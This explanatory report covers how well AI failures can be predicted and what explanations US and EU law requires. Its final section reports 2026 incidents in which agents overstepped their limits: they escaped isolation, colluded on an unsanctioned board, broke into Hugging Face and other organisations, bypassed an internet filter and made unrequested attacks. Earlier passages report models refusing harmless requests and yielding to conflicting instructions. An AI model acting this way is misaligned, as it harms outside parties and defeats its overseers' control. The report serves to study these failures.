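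Predictions get worse on new benchmarks, especially for models that reason at length before answering. The AUROC of predictions based on demand ratings fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks for o1, which reasons this way, and from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, which doesn't. Zhou and colleagues think predictions worsen on unfamiliar questions mainly because the predictors were trained on too few combinations of demands. They also point to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail (o1 got 84% right overall). They expect more varied and harder questions to improve the predictions, but they haven't shown this. Today's models are considerably stronger than o1, so predicting their failures from the ratings would require even harder questions.

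### What people expect of a model

Most users have no such predictor and judge from the answers they have already seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected data on how people use a model's answer to one question to judge whether it will get another right, and found that these inferences were predictable. They also found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to use it for.

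In an invented example, a user gains 1 for each right answer and loses c for each wrong one, so she should use a model only if she thinks its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). She can choose between two models, and she correctly estimates how accurate each is on hard questions. Because she has seen the stronger model solve hard questions, she assumes it almost never gets easy ones wrong.

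| Model | Right on hard questions | Right on easy questions | Her estimate for easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 20% | 95% | 95% |
| Stronger | 80% | 85% | 99% |

If she loses 1 for each mistake, she uses a model whenever she thinks it is more likely than not to be right. She then gains an average of 1.3 from one hard and one easy question with the stronger model, and 0.9 with the weaker one, which she uses only for the easy question. If she loses 9 for each mistake, she needs to be 90% confident, so she uses either model only for easy questions. The weaker model then gains her an average of 0.5 per easy question, while the stronger one loses her 0.5 because she overestimates its accuracy on easy questions, even though it is right more often overall.

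Language models can succeed at difficult questions and fail at easy ones in the same field, as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out. Users can therefore infer less safely from a model's success on hard questions that it will handle easy ones than they could with a human accountant, who is unlikely to understand tax law and fail at addition. Pacchiardi and colleagues also cite an online challenge by Nicholas Carlini in which people did only slightly better than guessing when they predicted whether GPT-4 would succeed.

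Vafa and co-authors show that greater capability can backfire, but leave open how often it does. They studied people's inferences in aggregate, though individuals may differ, and expect those inferences to change as people get used to language models. Users have had two more years of practice since then, but the models have changed too. The researchers suggest interfaces that help people see where a model does well. A calibrated predictor could supply that information if it works on the questions people actually ask.

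### Changing a question step by step

Demand ratings also reveal little about the effect of wording, since a model may answer one version of a question correctly and another wrongly even when both get nearly the same ratings. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested which kinds of change cause models to fail, using 4,473 altered versions of 100 school arithmetic problems, with up to five levels of severity.

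Six kinds of change to a problem leave its correct answer the same: rewording, spelling mistakes, altered formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra padding and conflicting instructions. A seventh makes the problem impossible to answer, so the model should refuse or point out the fault. Automated checks, including a language model acting as judge, removed versions that changed the problem in some other way.

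For each kind of change, Golsefid reports a model's collapse point, which is the lowest severity level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems. A model that gets 95% of the originals right collapses at the first level where it gets less than 76%. A model can withstand one kind of change at every level and collapse early under another, and a single average would hide that difference.

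The four models tested were o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the small open model Phi-4-mini. The stronger ones coped well with rewording, spelling mistakes and formatting. GPT-4o mini failed on some problems with added context that Gemini solved easily. The performance of all four fell sharply when they were given conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion to use a different method to a command presented as coming from an administrator.

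The models also did badly on problems with an impossible premise, such as someone taking 15 eggs from a box of 12. They tended to calculate an answer instead of pointing out that this can't happen, although they reliably refused to answer when a problem left out necessary information or cited invented evidence.

These results give users a rough warning of where to expect failures, at least on arithmetic and with models of this strength, which are well behind the best of 2026. Some of the failures on conflicting instructions could be obedience, because the test counts only the original answer as correct, and a user who writes "ignore that and multiply instead" may want the model to multiply. The failures on impossible premises are better evidence of a fault, since nobody benefits from a confident answer to an unanswerable question.

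### Failures learned from training data

Golsefid chose the kinds of change in advance, so she could find only the weaknesses she thought to look for. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, searched for unexpected weaknesses and asked where they came from. Post-training is the stage that turns a model trained to continue text into an assistant. Developers build separate sets of examples for it, such as one for writing code and another for refusing harmful requests. If the coding examples happen to use formal language, the model may learn to treat formal language as a request for code.

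When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It evidently had the right sum, but something about the question led it to contradict itself. GPT-5.1 turned a user's list of suggestions, such as going for a walk if it was sunny, into a computer program. When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked a child in a room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle.

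Murray and colleagues found such cases with a search program called SURF, which describes prompts by features, such as being in Russian or asking for a yes-or-no answer. A language model writes prompts that combine up to five features, the model under test responds, and a judge scores how clearly each response shows a given fault. The next round is more likely to use features from the highest-scoring prompts. The table shows how many of each search's final 75 prompts produced the fault.

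| Model | Needless code | Ignoring the user's other needs | Wrongly contradicting the user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 12% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 63% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 88% | 12% | 13% |
| Tülu 3 | 47% | 100% | 85% | 97% |

The program was looking for prompts that cause the fault, so these figures show how easy such prompts were to find, not how often the model fails in ordinary use. A model with a figure of 100% may still answer most harmless requests.

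The faults were fairly stable under rewording. The researchers took 45 of the top prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each in 20 ways and ran every version 100 times. In most of the searches, the models still failed in tens of percent of runs, only slightly less often than with the original wording. Someone who knows what triggers such a fault can therefore predict it for untried prompts.

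Murray and colleagues built a second program, TURF, to find the triggers. It looks for a feature of the prompt that accompanies the same behaviour in the training examples, and produces explanations of the form "when the prompt contains this feature, the model behaves in this way". A user can test an explanation by removing the feature from the prompt and running the model again.

Researchers applied TURF to Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is all public, and traced many of its faults to simple causes, such as two things that happened to occur together in a dataset or a narrow set of examples used to represent a broad idea. Outsiders can only guess at the triggers for the commercial models because they can't see the training data. The developers of those models could run the same search before release and correct the examples, which would be better than warning users about the fault.

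### Signals inside the model

Signals from inside a model as it processes a question can also help predict whether it will fail. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such signals to predict when rewording would turn a right answer into a wrong one. They took 500 multiple-choice questions, each in six altered versions, and kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

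Their simplest signal is the margin, the gap between the model's score for the correct option and its score for the best wrong one on the original question. They then added two internal measures: how far the rewording has moved the model's activations by a certain layer, and how much that difference grows or shrinks over the next few layers. In Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, they measured this change between layers 52 and 54.

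| Model | Right answers that became wrong | AUROC, margin alone | AUROC, margin and internal measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 193 of 2,394 | 0.869 | 0.953 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 185 of 2,568 | 0.787 | 0.910 |

Hu and colleagues define the margin by the correct answer, which a user usually doesn't know. But they kept only questions that the model got right, and for those the margin is the gap between the probabilities of its top two options. Anyone who can see the probabilities can calculate that gap after one run on the original question, before rewording it. Squaring the gap gives the decision potential that Liang and colleagues proposed as a sign of closeness to the boundary, so the result supports using a low potential as a warning. The potential doesn't indicate whether the original answer was right.

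The internal measures become available much later, after both the original and the reworded question have run through 54 of Qwen's 64 layers. Finishing both runs from there takes little extra computation and shows whether the answer has changed. The AUROC of 0.953 is therefore a result about how failures develop inside the model, and isn't much use as an advance warning. The score did find damaging rewordings in a search that didn't use the model's answers to them. Of the rewordings it rated as risky, 20.0% made the model fail, compared with 2.5% of those it rated as safe.

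The figure is probably somewhat optimistic too, since the researchers chose the layers using the same set of questions. When they applied the finished score to reworded questions from ReClor, another multiple-choice set, its AUROC for Qwen was 0.926, while the margin alone reached 0.956. The score also predicted that 10.0% of the answers would become wrong, but only 2.5% did. A revised score reached an AUROC of 0.978, but the researchers developed it after seeing the first result, and the comparison is based on only 15 failures.

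A further experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests why these failures are so hard to foresee. They put the answer options of reworded ReClor questions in four different orders. Of the 32 rewordings that made Qwen fail, 28 did so in only one order and none did in all four, so even a detailed description of a question's content could not have predicted this pattern. The faults that Murray and colleagues found survive rewording, apparently because the model has learned a rule that a tester can discover and state. Failures that depend on the order of the options seem more likely to occur because the prompt is close to the decision boundary, where almost any small change can matter. A developer can estimate the risk of these failures from the margin, but would have to run the exact prompt to know the outcome.

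## Explanations and advance testing in deployed systems

Beyond a legal minimum, a bank chooses what to tell the people it refuses, and a developer chooses what to tell customers about a model's limits. The minimum for explanations differs a good deal between the United States and the European Union.

### Credit refusals in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to a statement of reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to be specific and give the "principal reasons" for the refusal. A letter that says only that the applicant's credit score was too low breaks this rule. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

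The commentary lets lenders choose how to pick the reasons and gives two example methods. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants or for those who only just passed. In the loan model, our applicant (income 30, savings 20) gets 60 points for income and 20 for savings. Suppose people who only just pass have an average income of 32 and average savings of 36.

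| Comparison group | Points short on income | Points short on savings | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (income 45, savings 30) | 30 | 10 | Income |
| Applicants who only just passed (income 32, savings 36) | 4 | 16 | Savings |

Either reason can therefore lawfully be given as the main one for the same refusal. The first comparison gives the same figures as SHAP. The second seems closer to what a refused applicant wants to know, because it compares her with people near the decision boundary.

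Under the commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address too briefly. The law requires the stated reasons to be true, but they need not help the applicant win approval, so many of the reason lists that Cheon and colleagues found useless for that purpose might still satisfy it.

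The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the main point of *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) was that a lender can't excuse a missing explanation by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. The CFPB also warned that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. In a 2023 circular, it told lenders not to tick the closest reason on a sample form. For example, if a model refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inaccurate.

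The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* counts 67 documents withdrawn that day and notes that the CFPB didn't dispute the content of any of them. The agency had turned against issuing guidance in general, and it may reinstate some of the documents.

The withdrawal removed the regulator's official guidance on how to give reasons, which applicants could cite and lenders could follow. It did not change the Act or Regulation B, so a lender that uses a neural network still has to give specific and accurate reasons.

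### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this amounts to a right to an explanation. Whether the GDPR gave people this right was still in dispute when Wachter and colleagues made their proposal.

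The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score indicating very good credit, which contradicted the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that she was entitled to more information. Dun & Bradstreet sent nothing further, and the authority enforcing the ruling decided that the company had done enough.

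An expert appointed by a second Austrian court proposed that she receive the formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. Under the proposal, the company would also have to supply scores calculated with the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice instead held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form, and that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. It added that the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell the woman how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

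A counterfactual explanation is therefore one way to meet the duty, if the national court agrees, but the Court did not require one. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise says only that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

The Court also did not discuss how small the change in a counterfactual should be, whether the person could make it, or whether the lender must honour the counterfactual later. These points largely determine whether a counterfactual is useful. A lender that knows of several true counterfactuals may apparently choose which to send.

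The words "actually applied" may matter more, because they exclude any reason the model didn't use. The Court added that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the assessment behind the refusal and the favourable one it sent her. A company can't refuse to answer just by invoking trade secrets. It must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A court with access to the formula could also check whether a counterfactual is valid.

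The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, adds a second right. As reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86*, it lets a person obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision, and of the decision's main elements, from the organisation that uses the system. The right covers most of the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include systems that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. Unlike the GDPR right, it extends to decisions that a human makes based on a model's output.

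*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A contribution from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that the right will probably have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already provides a similar one.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect six days earlier, postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems but did not postpone Article 86. The official text from the Council of the European Union (2026) postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the general starting date as unchanged.

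But the Article 86 right to an explanation may cover few systems so far. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. For Annex III systems, these rules start to apply on 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and the Omnibus doesn't settle which of them is right.

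Systems already in use could remain outside the Act for much longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether a bank changes a system's design by retraining the same kind of model on new data. For now, a refused applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

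### What happens after people get reasons

Some of the best evidence from real use comes from online forums, where moderators remove posts and sometimes explain why. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have a later post removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from automated tools.

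If the explanations caused the improvement, they reduce rule-breaking with little effort. But moderators choose whom to write to, and they may prefer people who seem to have made an honest mistake. Suppose moderators remove posts by 1,000 well-meaning users, 20% of whom will break a rule again, and by 1,000 troublemakers, 60% of whom will. Suppose also that explanations have no effect, and that moderators send them to 800 of the well-meaning users and 200 of the troublemakers. Then 28% of the users who received an explanation would break a rule again, compared with 52% of those who didn't.

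| Group | Well-meaning users | Troublemakers | Break a rule again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got an explanation | 800 | 200 | 28% |
| Got none | 200 | 800 | 52% |

Rule-breaking is nearly halved in the row with explanations, but the explanations may not have caused the whole difference. Jhaver and co-authors used regression models to adjust for recorded differences, but these models can't adjust for a moderator's unrecorded impression of a user. People who leave the site after a removal also can't have another post removed, so an explanation that drove troublemakers away would look the same in the data as one that reformed them.

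*Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2024) compared users who had seen explanations addressed to others with similar users who hadn't. The bystanders later posted more. Matching similar users is a stronger design than a plain comparison, but it can still mislead if the groups differ in ways the data don't record. The result also concerns participation more than harm.

In *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online science discussions*, Matias (2019) displayed the rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions. Newcomers' compliance was more than 8 percentage points higher there than in discussions without the notices. This is good evidence that telling people the rules in advance can change their behaviour, although the notices did not explain decisions after they were made.

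Forums are also an easy case. A notice such as "we removed this because the title isn't a question" gives the user a rule they can follow immediately. Few people denied credit by a model could act on the reasons that quickly, and the model may have no rule that fits in a sentence.

The nearest thing to a field trial of explanations in lending tested the disclosure of credit scores. For *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021) worked with a lender that had over 400,000 student borrowers. The lender emailed a randomly chosen group to say they could view their credit score, and these borrowers became less likely to pay late. Feedback from a scoring system can therefore change financial behaviour, but the trial didn't test whether a list of reasons or a counterfactual would have worked better than the score alone. It also covered only people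 who already had loans.

It is hard to find trials that randomly vary the explanation given to rejected job applicants and follow what happens to them. Employers have little incentive to run one, since a detailed explanation could help an applicant sue.

Medicine has more data from real use, but studies there rarely vary the explanation. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) reported in *Nature Medicine* on TREWS, a system in five US hospitals that warns of sepsis and shows clinicians the signs behind each alert. Among patients with sepsis, the adjusted death rate was 18.7% lower, in relative terms, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. Some of this difference may arise because clinicians responded faster to clearer cases or on quieter wards. Because every alert came with its signs, the study also can't separate the effect of showing them from that of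 the alert itself. The randomised trial by Jabbour and colleagues separated the two effects, but used written cases instead of patients.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official who checked a high-scoring application received no information about why the model had given it that score.

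Parents received just as little explanation. Officials asked them for more evidence without telling them what was wrong, and some who requested their files received pages with most of the text blacked out. Small errors in the paperwork could lead the authority to reclaim a family's entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

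The parents needed officials to tell them what was wrong with their claims, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution, and an explanation of the model would not have told them this. The officials, however, could have used an explanation of the score. "This application would have scored lower if the applicant were Dutch" would have given them grounds to distrust the score, and might have led somebody to object to the model itself. It is uncertain whether officials would have acted on such an explanation, given how little heatmaps helped clinicians to resist a biased model.

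The lack of reasons clearly made the decisions harder to challenge. It is unclear how much of the harm it caused, because no comparable group of families received reasons and faced the same rules. Until October 2019 the highest administrative court accepted that the authority could reclaim the full amount, so a parent who fully understood her case could still have lost it. Investigators also targeted families because of the childcare agency they used, without relying on the model's score. Comparing scores by nationality would probably have exposed the bias sooner than explaining individual cases, as Wachter and colleagues expected of bias in general.

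### Limits declared before use

The AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to inform the organisations that use them about the systems' performance and risks. Under RGPD's *Article 13*, a system must be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must come with clear and complete instructions. These must state the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the developer has tested and that users can expect, along with any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. They must also cover risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people.

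Article 15 requires the instructions to state the accuracy figures and how they are measured. It also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, and to resist deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples.

These duties haven't started. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's updated copy of *Article 13*. The Council of the European Union says the delay is partly because the technical standards aren't ready.

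Such standards are badly needed for robustness, because the level a developer declares depends heavily on how it is measured. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, an attack gave an upper limit of 74% for one network, and a verifier gave a lower limit of 35.5% for another. A developer who could choose the method would presumably declare an upper limit.

Even a well-measured average doesn't show which applicants a model will misjudge, and neither Article 13 nor Article 15 requires the developer to locate the decision boundary. The duty to warn also covers only known or foreseeable circumstances. It would have covered image classifiers' weakness to adversarial examples, which researchers have known about for more than a decade, but probably not a chatbot's tendency to treat a parent's emergency as a riddle until somebody had searched for such faults.

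A general-purpose chatbot or coding agent is not usually a high-risk system, so these articles rarely apply to it. Its developer typically publishes a system card instead, which reports the results of tests on the model. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI forecasts how often the model will break particular rules in ordinary conversations. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) is partly about capability. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

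Users can learn from such cards what a model can do and how it tends to behave in conversation. This information does not predict how often an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) will go beyond what its operator has authorised, as several agents did in 2026.

### Whether testing foresaw the events of 2026

In July, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them.

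Testing had not revealed this behaviour in advance; it arose during a test that OpenAI had designed on the assumption that the agents would stay isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were the likely cause.

Anthropic had a similar failure. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that three Anthropic models had broken into real organisations during evaluations that staff had set up incorrectly. The evaluations went back to April, and Anthropic disclosed the breaches at the end of July. Here too, the harm happened during the tests, which gave no warning of it. A model that attacks a target because it was wrongly connected to the internet may be roughly following its instructions, so some of these cases are better evidence about the test set-up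 than about the model.

By September, OpenAI knew that its agents might leave their permitted environment and had strengthened its controls. An agent in a training run still got past a filter on internet access, in a way OpenAI had not foreseen, and put questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models.

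Rarity doesn't seem to explain why earlier tests gave so little warning. The UK's AI Security Institute later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network, with OpenAI's security filters switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Even at 6.3%, fifty runs have a 96% chance of showing the behaviour at least once.

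To find a tendency this common, a developer would therefore need a test in which the agent has something out of bounds to attack, and somebody to check whether it attacks. The developer wouldn't need millions of tests or an extrapolation from small probabilities. The percentages apply only to that simulation, and they could be much higher or lower in real work with the filters on.

Advance testing succeeded most clearly when it led OpenAI not to release a model. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters reported that the company dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

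OpenAI had spent the summer dealing with the same kind of failure and already knew what to look for, so the case is evidence that testing can detect a known problem in a new model. It is weaker evidence that testing can detect unknown problems. Because the release didn't happen, no one can compare the test results with the model's behaviour in public use, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4.
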